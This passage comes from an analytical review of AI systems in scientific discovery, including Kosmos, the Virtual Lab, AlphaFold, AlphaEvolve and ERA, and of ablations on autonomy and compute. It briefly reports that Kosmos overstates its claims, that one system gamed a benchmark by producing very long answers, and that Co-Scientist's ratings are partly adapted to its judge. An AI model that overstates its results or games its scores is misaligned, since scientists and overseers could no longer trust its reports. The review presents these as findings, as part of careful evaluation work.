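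A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks, some to a data-analysis agent and some to a literature agent. It adds summaries of their results to a "world model", which it uses to choose the next tasks. This world model is a structured record that shares findings across hundreds of tasks, whereas LawZero's world model generates theories. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that in an average run the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, nearly ten times as much code as Robin.

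Kosmos has much more freedom than Robin, because each cycle depends on what the last one found. People can't intervene until the run is over. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

#### How often its statements were right

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The table gives the published percentages and the whole-number counts that fit them.

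| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations, the weakest type of statement, are the most important for discovery because a new mechanism is nearly always an interpretation. With only 19 such statements, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be from 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think the score is low because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. They also say that it tends to overstate its claims. A typical discovery in a report rests on 25 claims, so at the overall accuracy rate about five would be wrong.

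The announced claim that one Kosmos run does six months of work is based on estimates from seven academic groups of how long the findings would have taken them. Mitchener and colleagues also calculated that a person would need 707 hours, or about four months, to read 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each and run 166 analyses at two hours each. That is the time needed to repeat everything Kosmos did, but a scientist with a good idea of where to look might read fifty papers and run ten analyses.

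The groups also reported that the number of valuable findings grew roughly in proportion to the number of cycles, up to 20. Longer runs give Kosmos more chances to follow up its own results, but they also use more computing, so the trend can't show which of the two helped.

#### The seven discoveries

| Finding | Relation to earlier work |
|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Repeated an unpublished result |
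| Humidity during heating strongly affects the performance of perovskite solar cells | Repeated a result from a 2025 preprint, and added a link between solvent vapour and current |
| The number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution in several species | Repeated a result from a 2025 preprint |
| More of the protein SOD2 in the blood may reduce scarring in the heart | Strengthened a known correlation; a human team found the same protein |
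| A known genetic variant may protect against type 2 diabetes by changing the activity of the gene SSR1 | Proposed a mechanism |
| In Alzheimer's disease, proteins around neurons start to decline at a particular stage | Used a new method to date a decline that people had also found |
| Ageing neurons in one brain region lose enzymes called flippases | New, according to the team |

Mitchener and colleagues count the last four as novel contributions, but describe only the flippase finding as a discovery that researchers had not already made.

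The first three are useful tests because researchers already had the answers but, as far as the team can tell, Kosmos had not seen them. This is least certain for the third, because the preprint was online and may have been in the models' training data. The team therefore repeated the run with older models and got the same main results. All three tests used the original researchers' data, however, which makes close agreement easier. In the brain-cooling study, for example, the sizes of the changes in the top 15 chemicals matched almost perfectly. Nine of Kosmos's top 15 chemicals were also in the researchers' top 15, which is a better sign of independent judgment.

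The prompt for the SOD2 run also named the statistical packages to use, which was a lot of help. Kosmos and the human team each found 32 proteins, 31 of them the same. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a particular binding site, but the databases the team checked list no such site there.

In the diabetes study, Kosmos tested whether any of 12 proteins that control genes were linked to the genes near the variant, and found one link (p = 0.042). Twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time, so this is weak evidence unless Kosmos had adjusted for the number of tests. The team found other data that support a role for SSR1, but those data don't confirm the link Kosmos found.

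The flippase finding is more interesting because Kosmos's second analysis depended on the result of its first, so a fixed list of analyses might not have included it. Flippases keep a certain fat on the inner side of a cell's membrane. When this fat appears on the outside, it signals immune cells in the brain to eat the cell. Kosmos first found that one flippase declined with age. It then checked whether others made up for the loss and found that nine more had also declined. It suggested that these neurons are vulnerable because immune cells start to remove them.

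People collected and cleaned the data before each run, and in the Alzheimer's study they also ordered the samples by disease progression. Preliminary runs for three of the seven discoveries gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data. After each run, specialists had to find the valuable claims in the reports, which Mitchener and colleagues describe as slow work with no reliable automated substitute.

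### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

Researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub used the Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents, to redesign nanobodies (small antibody fragments) so that they would bind to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. They described the system in *Nature* in 2025. A commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, explains how it works. One agent acts as the principal investigator and sets the agenda. Others act as specialists, such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert, and a critic looks for mistakes.

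These agents didn't invent a nanobody from nothing. They built a pipeline that modifies four known ones, using three existing programs:

1. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, evaluates possible mutations.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how the altered nanobody and the viral protein fit together.
3. Rosetta, a program based largely on physics, refines the predicted structure.

A weighted score combines the results and ranks the candidates. The best designs accumulated several mutations, and one design changed the same position twice, which suggests that the search proceeded step by step and could revise earlier choices.

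The Virtual Lab's pipeline produced 92 nanobody designs, and laboratory tests showed that bacteria could make most of them in good quantities. The two standout designs were a version of the nanobody Nb21 that gained binding to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and a version of Ty1 that gained binding to JN.1. These two are about 2% of the designs, which may be a good result for a hard problem. Mitchener and colleagues write that the Virtual Lab's nanobodies neutralise the virus, but the commentary reports only binding, and a nanobody can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells.

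Much of this work depended on specialised predictors. The agents chose the tools, wrote the code and decided how to weight the scores, but ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta produced the scores used to compare mutations. Once the pipeline existed, it could run on an ordinary computer without any agents. A protein engineer might well have chosen the same programs, since all three were well known. Testing designs from such an engineer's pipeline alongside the agents' designs would show what the agents added.

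### Who made the seven decisions

| Decision | Robin | Kosmos | Virtual Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People named the disease; the system chose the mechanism to target | People wrote the objective and supplied the data | People set the goal |
| Hypothesis | System | System | Agents chose the approach; predictors scored the mutations |
| Selection | System ranked the drugs, with instructions based on experts' choices; people picked how many to test | System chose what to pursue; people picked the findings to highlight | The agents' weighted score |
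| Experiment design | System proposed the test; people changed the material and set the doses | People designed the original experiments; the system designed the analyses | Agents designed the computer pipeline; people designed the laboratory tests |
| Execution | People | People did the original experiments; the system ran the analyses | Software made the designs; people made and tested the nanobodies |
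| Analysis | System, with experts' prompts; people checked it | System; people checked it | People |
| Stopping | People | System ended the run; people judged the results | People |

People did the laboratory validation for the Virtual Lab, although the commentary on it credits such systems with the ability to "autonomously generate and validate functional therapeutic molecules". Of the three systems, Kosmos made the most consecutive decisions without a person, but only because the slow and expensive part of the research was already finished when it started.

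### Confirmation since publication

Robin's evidence for ripasudil now goes beyond a single cell line. Edison Scientific's announcement *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) mentions tests on primary human retinal cells, which come directly from human tissue and usually behave more like cells in the eye. But these tests are part of Robin's own *Nature* paper, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (2026). Silvia Finnemann, who co-wrote the 2021 study of ROCK and phagocytosis, is a co-author of that paper. Her involvement probably improved the experiments, but it also means that they are not an independent replication. Nature Asia reported that, at publication, the drug still needed preclinical tests and clinical trials for this use.

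Other groups have studied ripasudil independently. *A human-specific RPGR isoform and a clinically approved Rho/ROCK inhibitor ameliorate defects* reports that the drug corrected cell defects linked to an inherited retinal disease. The paper also cites animal studies in which the eye drops protected the retina, and ongoing trials in other eye conditions. These results make it more plausible that the drug could reach the retina and help there, but none of the studies tests whether it slows dry macular degeneration.

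Laboratory experiments following up Kosmos's work on SOD2 were under way in November 2025. The team checked the flippase finding by further analysing existing data. The same pattern appeared in another research group's dataset, although the changes were smaller, and in brain tissue from people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease. These results make a fluke in the original data less likely, but they don't show that losing flippases harms the neurons. Restoring the enzymes in ageing mice and counting the surviving neurons could test that.

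The Virtual Lab's two best nanobodies have passed binding tests run by the team that made them, but they would need evidence from infected cells and animals before they could become a treatment. In their August 2026 review, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues found that laboratories had confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis was "still often anecdotal". They attribute much of the difficulty to the cost of each test. In mathematics, a program can often check a candidate answer immediately, whereas a biologist may wait weeks for a result that only partly answers the question.

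## What predictors and fixed search programs have discovered without an agent

Some of the best-known results of AI in science came from systems that do no planning. A predictor only turns an input into an estimate, and a fixed search program calls a model repeatedly in a routine that programmers wrote in advance. Their results are useful to compare with those of agentic systems because none of them can be due to a model's freedom to choose its next step.

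### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that finding a single shape in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids and from related proteins in other species, which help because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together over evolution. It outputs a position for each atom and a confidence score for each amino acid.

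The evidence for AlphaFold 2's accuracy is unusually good. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP ask teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone in the 2020 round was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 passed this test on dozens of proteins, with outside judges and competitors who faced the same questions, whereas Co-Scientist passed a similar test once, with the phage tails.

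Google DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one that scientists have catalogued. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Kohli says over three million scientists in 190 countries have used it, but that is the company's own figure, and it measures use rather than discoveries. A structure also leaves out much of what biologists want to know. Kohli lists how proteins move and what they do among the open questions.

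### GNoME

GNoME, also from Google DeepMind, predicts which crystals are stable. Physicists can calculate this from quantum mechanics, but the calculation is slow, so GNoME learned to approximate it. The team used it to screen millions of candidates, ran the full calculation on the promising ones and trained the next version on the results. According to Kohli, this process found 2.2 million new materials, of which GNoME predicted that 380,000 were stable enough to be of practical interest. Scientists had previously found about 48,000 stable materials, 20,000 by experiment and 28,000 by calculation.

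Google DeepMind estimated that GNoME's predictions were worth 800 years of scientific progress. That estimate counts a predicted crystal as equal to a known one, and some materials scientists strongly disagree. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. One likely problem is that a known disordered material can be listed as a new, ordered one, an error that also undermined the A-Lab's claims. A new, stable crystal can also lack any useful property.

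GNoME's list could still be valuable. Di Gianluca and colleagues got three new, correctly predicted crystals from 34 attempts, or about 9%. At that rate, GNoME's list would yield about 34,000. But nobody has shown that the rate applies to GNoME, and chemists would still have to work out which entries on the list those are.

### How far the predictors support LawZero's claim

Bengio and colleagues cite AlphaFold to support their claim that scientific progress doesn't need agency. The example fits because AlphaFold returns the same structure whatever the user plans to do with it, and it cannot act on the world. GNoME fits almost as well, although it was used in a loop of screening and retraining that was already a simple search.

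But people did nearly all the rest of the research. Protein folding had been a recognised challenge for fifty years. Kohli says the problem suited AI because it had a vast number of possible answers, a measurable goal, and a large stock of structures from decades of laboratory work. Other scientists had supplied the structures, and CASP's organisers the measure. Google DeepMind's team redesigned the system after the 2018 version proved too inaccurate for scientific use.

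AlphaFold therefore shows that a non-agentic system can do one very hard step of research after people have turned it into a prediction problem. LawZero hopes for a single system that can also propose theories and experiments in a wide range of fields, many of which lack data comparable to AlphaFold's or an agreed measure of success.

### Propose, run, score, keep

Fixed search programs can do something that a predictor can't, which is to test their own proposals. The routine has four steps:

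1. Propose. The scaffold picks one or more earlier programs and asks a language model for an improved version.
2. Run. The scaffold runs the new program.
3. Score. An evaluator, which is a checker that returns a number, measures how good the result is.
4. Keep. If the program is good enough, it joins an archive, and the cycle starts again.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, was the first well-known system of this kind. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote only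 a short function that ranked the points. Fixed code then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from short functions to whole programs. If the archive kept only the highest-scoring programs, near-copies of one program would soon fill it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to prevent this. The search can run several separate populations or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

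AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in AI. The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. A computer can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 matrix of blocks and use the same method to multiply the blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels of blocks, which gives (48/49)⁵ = 0.90, or about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38, improved on it for 14 and fell short on two. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies the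 system to the theoretical question of how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrix.

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open problems in mathematics. Kohli reports that it matched the best known answer in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. These rates don't apply to open problems in general, because the team needed problems for which a program could score an answer. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and so cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

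Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered, testing each version on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). In one version, the model always started from the same program instead of building on earlier attempts. Other versions left background information out of the prompt or used only a small language model. Each change made the results worse, so the search and the model both contributed. But none of these versions let the model choose its own next step, so the tests can't show whether more freedom would have helped.

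AlphaEvolve's approach doesn't seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source program of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. CodeEvolve's developers had the advantage of knowing which scores were possible.

Fixed search programs can require more human work than they appear to. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. The user also writes a description of the problem and a first program, usually a naive one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months refining their goals. Some constraints only became apparent once the search had started. For example, a mathematician might assume that a solution has to obey a certain rule, then discover that the evaluator never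 checked it.

### ERA

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) uses a similar routine to write scientific software, as Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. The paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, when Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, also announced a prototype for outside testers.

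ERA keeps every program it writes in a tree and uses a formula to decide which one to extend:

priority(u) = r(u) + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V(u))

Here r(u) is the rank of program u among the n programs so far, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. V(u) counts u and every program descended from it. N is the sum of V(u) over the whole tree, and c sets how much the search explores. The team found that c = 1 worked well.

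Suppose there are 10 programs and N is 36. The best program has already led to four others, so its priority is 1 + 0.1 × 6/6 = 1.10. The second best has r = 0.89 and has led to none, so its priority is 0.89 + 0.1 × 6/2 = 1.19. ERA therefore extends the second-best program. This method lets ERA return to any old program when a promising line stops improving. The language model only writes the code and doesn't choose which program to extend.

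In one test, ERA wrote programs to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from many laboratories. The programs had to remove the differences between laboratories but keep the real differences between cells. The team supplied the problem, the scoring code and usually an idea to follow. ERA developed its programs on one dataset, and the team compared them with 15 published methods on others. Of ERA's 87 methods, 40 beat all the published ones. The best one corrected the data with ComBat, the top published method, and then linked similar cells with BBKNN, another known method. It scored 14% higher than ComBat alone. The ComBat step first appeared on attempt 429.

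The ideas came from several sources:

| Source of the idea | Methods that beat every published one |
|---|---|
| Ten existing methods, plus one run with no idea supplied | 6 of 11 |
| Pairs of these 11 methods | 29 of 55 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 4 of 9 |
| Co-Scientist | 1 of 12 |

Co-Scientist's twelve ideas did much worse than those from a script that simply paired up existing methods. Twelve is a small sample, and Co-Scientist's ideas may have been more ambitious and therefore riskier. Still, this is a rare case in which researchers tested an agentic system's ideas alongside a mechanical alternative.

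ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions across the United States. Its average error score was 26, against 29 for the official forecast, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. The test was retrospective. ERA chose each model using only data from earlier weeks, but the expert teams had to submit theirs before anyone knew how the season would turn out.

#### Search against repeated sampling

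To test whether the search helps only because it gives the model many attempts, Aygün and colleagues had five language models each write 1,000 independent programs. They compared the best of these with the best programs from an ERA search with 128 attempts. The flu scores are errors, so lower is better.

| Language model | Cell data, best of 1,000 | Cell data, ERA | Flu forecasts, best of 1,000 | Flu forecasts, ERA |
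|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons while using about an eighth as many attempts, so building on earlier results helps. The benefit varies a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasting error fell by 21%, while both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gains are within the normal variation between runs. GPT-5 without the search got the highest score of all on the cell data.

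The team also tried several agentic configurations while developing ERA, but the simple loop performed best overall on their development benchmark, 16 data-analysis contests from the website Kaggle. FutureHouse had a similar experience with Robin when it replaced the model's free choice of tools with a fixed sequence. However, Kaggle contests suit a fixed loop because every submission gets a score immediately and the goal never changes.

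*Nature*'s referees were divided about what ERA had achieved. In the *Peer Review File*, one objected that the tests mainly showed optimisation rather than scientific discovery. Another pointed out that the cell types in the benchmark came from other models' groupings of the data, so a higher score might not mean better biology. The published paper accepts part of this criticism, distinguishing improving predictive models from genuine discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes.

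### Are these systems agents?

Google calls these systems agents. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an "evolutionary coding agent", and Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, describe a tool built with AlphaEvolve and ERA as "an agentic research engine". There are good reasons for the name. A search that writes hundreds of programs, each building on earlier results, pursues the goal of a high score over many steps. The model can respond to a failure by trying a completely different method. One of ERA's referees thought "agent" accurately described its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues' own argument also supports the name, since they judge agency by the whole assembly, and here the assembly has a clear goal.

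The case against calling such a system an agent is that the model never chooses what to pursue. People set the problem and the measure of success, and fixed rules determine which program to work on next. The model can't change the question, run a different kind of experiment or decide that the evidence is good enough to stop. Programmers ran evolutionary searches with random changes to code long before language models existed, and those searches would be agents too if pursuing a score over many steps were enough. A language model suggests much better changes, but they serve the same purpose in the search.

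Of the three pillars, fixed search programs have a goal and a capable model but very few affordances, which places them between LawZero's design and a system such as Kosmos. LawZero might be able to build a similar search loop from its own components, with the Explainer proposing candidates and ordinary code choosing among them.

### General models take over a predictor's work

Kohli and Matias expect that a new era of discovery "won't come from narrow, specialized models, but general agents". In November 2026 OpenAI reported some evidence for the first half of that prediction in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes how the company's general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Researchers usually use specialised models such as RFdiffusion for this work. In an example from 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*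 (2026), the model had to design a small protein that binds to a receptor called IL-7Rα. It first proposed how the two might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.

In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA.

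RFdiffusion's original paper reported a success rate of 19%, compared with 10.9% in the GPT-6.2 experiment. The gap may not reflect the quality of the designs, because the two experiments used different targets and some proteins are much easier to bind than others. GPT-6.2's contribution to the 10.9% is also hard to determine. If the specialised models filtered out most of the poor designs, they may account for a large part of that success rate.

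A second experiment had much higher success rates, but its task was easier because it started from antibodies that already worked. OpenAI's models redesigned the parts of six nanobodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. For fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 new versions (66%) bound.

OpenAI also ran tests on computers, including MotifBench, in which models design proteins around a given piece of structure. Its strongest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, which designed the small proteins in the laboratory test, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI cautions that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

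These results make it less likely that protein design will always need a specialised model. They are weaker evidence about agency, because GPT-6 differs from RFdiffusion both in its general knowledge and in its freedom to write and run code. Testing GPT-6 without the ability to run code could separate the two effects. It would also help to send shapes from GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion through the same specialised models and test them in the same laboratory. Removing the specialised models would be harder, because GPT-6 is still weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, which AlphaFold 2 does well.

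## Separating autonomy from model strength, computing, tools and human selection

The table below shows who made each of the seven decisions in eight of the systems. Each entry names whoever made most of the decision. "Both" means that people and the system each made a substantial part of it, and "Rules" means that code written in advance determined it.

| System | Question | Hypothesis | Selection | Experiment design | Execution | Analysis | Stopping |
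|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero's Scientist AI (planned) | People | System | Both | Both | People | System | People |
| Sakana's AI Scientist, first version | People | System | Both | System | System | System | Rules |
| Sakana's AI Scientist, second version | People | System | People | System | System | System | Rules |
| Co-Scientist (leukaemia) | People | System | Both | People | People | People | People |
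| Robin | Both | System | Both | Both | People | System | People |
| Kosmos | People | System | Both | Both | Both | System | System |
| Virtual Lab | People | System | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| ERA | People | Both | Rules | People | Rules | Rules | Rules |

People set at least part of the question in every row, and nearly every system wrote its own hypotheses. The columns in between vary more. LawZero's planned system is meant to be non-agentic, but it would leave almost the same decisions to people as Robin, which is a team of agents.

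The table can't show what autonomy adds. Sakana's system made more of the decisions than Co-Scientist, but it also used different models, tools and budgets, and it worked in a field where experiments are cheap. Separating these effects requires ablations, which researchers have now run for most of the other possible factors but rarely for autonomy.

### Model strength

The language model is the easiest part of an agentic system to replace. Lu and colleagues had Sakana's AI Scientist write papers with models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and scored the papers with their automated reviewer. Newer models produced better papers, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). With the latest models, the average paper scored close to the borderline for workshop acceptance.

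The reviewer reads only the manuscript, so a model that writes more convincingly could score higher without doing better experiments. Each average also comes from only three or six runs. A single trend line covers both versions of the system, so if the newer models ran mostly in the newer version, some of the improvement that appears to come from the models came from the scaffold.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a cleaner test. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built a program called Albert in which a model plays several roles in turn. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks one to test or decides to stop, and a Technician runs the experiment with simulated instruments. ARIA tested Albert in five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world had about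 five laws unlike those on Earth, so the answers could not come from a model's training data.

ARIA kept the program the same and changed only the model, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores rose sharply but unevenly in the six months before June 2026. GPT-5.5 found all five laws in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics.

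The scores overstate how well the models did, because ARIA reported the best of three runs in each world and took no points off for false laws. A model that fully solves a world in 30% of its runs would appear to have solved it 66% of the time. But ARIA scored every model the same way, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the rise.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, directly compared the contributions of the model and the scaffold. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight fields, pairing each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with each of two scaffolds. They used separate test questions to measure how well each model could reason in each field. In a statistical model built to predict which runs would succeed, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the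 task for 30.1% and the scaffold for 1.5%.

Both scaffolds in the study let the model choose one tool after another in a loop, so the 1.5% is the difference between two similar agents. It doesn't measure how a fixed sequence of steps, or no scaffold at all, would have done, so it doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter. The three models differed much more from one another, and a factor that varies more will usually explain more of the variation in results.

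In a second experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues pasted steps from an earlier successful run into an agent's record before it started. In tasks with a well-defined procedure, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. In tasks that required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, only a nearly complete solution helped, which suggests that outside guidance was a poor substitute for the ability to reason, at least for these models.

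The records also suggest why autonomy may add little. The main reason to let a system choose its next step is that it can respond to the last result. Yet in 68% of the records the agent did not use evidence it had gathered, and in 71% it never revised a belief. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the records, and more recent models may do better.

### More computing

To test whether more test-time compute improves results, Gottweis and colleagues used 203 research goals, mostly biomedical, that people had given Co-Scientist by February 2025. They divided each run's hypotheses into ten chronological groups. The best rating and the average rating of the top ten hypotheses both rose during the run, with no sign of levelling off.

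These are Elo ratings from Co-Scientist's own tournament, with Gemini as the judge. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system doesn't optimise the ratings directly. But later hypotheses build on the tournament's winners and on the judge's most common criticisms, so they are partly adapted to the judge.

Suppose the judge slightly favours hypotheses that name a specific protein, whether or not it is the right one. These hypotheses would win more often, the system would generate more like them, and the ratings would rise even if the share of true hypotheses stayed the same. Similarly, Google's later system designed a medical question-answerer and raised its benchmark score by making the answers very long.

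Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their own best guess for each. The Co-Scientist team entered these guesses into the tournament, along with answers from several language models. Co-Scientist eventually received the highest ratings, but two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using far less computing and time.

This result weakens the case for the scaffold, because a better model provided much of the same benefit with less computing. Co-Scientist might still have outperformed these models if it had run on one of them. The team could have tested how much its structure adds by asking o3-mini-high for many answers, up to the same total computing, and having a judge pick the best.

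In a check that doesn't depend on the tournament, human experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist, two Gemini models and OpenAI's o1 on 11 of the goals, without knowing which system produced which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. It received 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is barely better than the 2.5 expected if four systems were ranked at random. Its ranks over 11 goals add up to 26, compared with an expected 27.5, and if the experts gave no ties, random ranking would produce a total of 26 or less about 39% of the time. The comparison also left out o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist also came out ahead when four language models served as judges, but the comparison was with the same three systems. Gottweis and colleagues say that these evaluations are too small for reliable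 conclusions.

Sakana's results have a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues compared 30 papers at each of four experiment budgets for the tree search, and found that papers scored higher with larger budgets. The scores again came from their own reviewer, and the averages stayed between about 3 and 4 out of 10.

### The same budget without the search

Any benefit from more computing may depend on how the system uses it. The simplest alternative to a search is best-of-N sampling, in which a checker keeps the best of N independent attempts.

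*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source search program similar to AlphaEvolve. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Best-of-N sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A slightly more elaborate method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, matched or beat it on six. With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems.

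Best-of-N sampling did less well on ten machine-learning contests. It matched or beat AIDE, a specialised search program, on only two, while the method that reuses earlier programs did so on six. Reusing earlier attempts therefore seems to help in some fields, even when the method picks them at random.

How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. In one of the mathematical problems, where the goal is the lowest possible bound, every search method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let the programs explore a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The rewrite improved the bound about 20 times as much as the original search had. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached its published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with hints but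 in only one of three without them.

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar finding about Smith's own agent. The agent had to write a program that finds short DNA patterns where proteins attach. At each step it wrote down a hypothesis, predicted the result, changed the code, ran a test and compared the outcome with its prediction. One of its programs beat a standard tool in the field. Smith then preregistered an ablation study and ran ten versions of the agent ten times each.

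For comparison, he collected about 200 single attempts by the same model and calculated the expected best of 15, because each agent run also had 15 attempts. Seven of the ten versions did no better than this. The table shows the full agent and a minimal version, which was given only the problem, the scoring method, a starting program and its own last attempt. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

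| Method | Average score on the benchmark used during the search | Best program's score on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Best of 15 single attempts | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 0.874 |

The full agent used 111 million tokens (pieces of text) per run, compared with about 15 million for 15 single attempts combined. The minimal loop was clearly the best on the benchmark used during the search, but its advantage disappeared on new data. Smith concludes that such agents only sample and recombine what a model learned in training, but one task and one model, GLM-4.7, are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Each single attempt used about a million tokens and could search the web, so it was a short agent session. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether an agent should continue or start again than about whether to use an agent at all.

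The clearest contrary result comes from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its system proposes ways to train a small language model faster, tests each idea and uses the results to propose the next batch. With GPT-5, the best of 240 ideas from this search clearly beat the best of 240 ideas generated independently. With Claude Opus 4.5, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. ERA's search also beat repeated sampling in most of its tests. A fixed algorithm ran both searches, so these results show that feedback helps, but not whether it helps to let a model choose its own next step.

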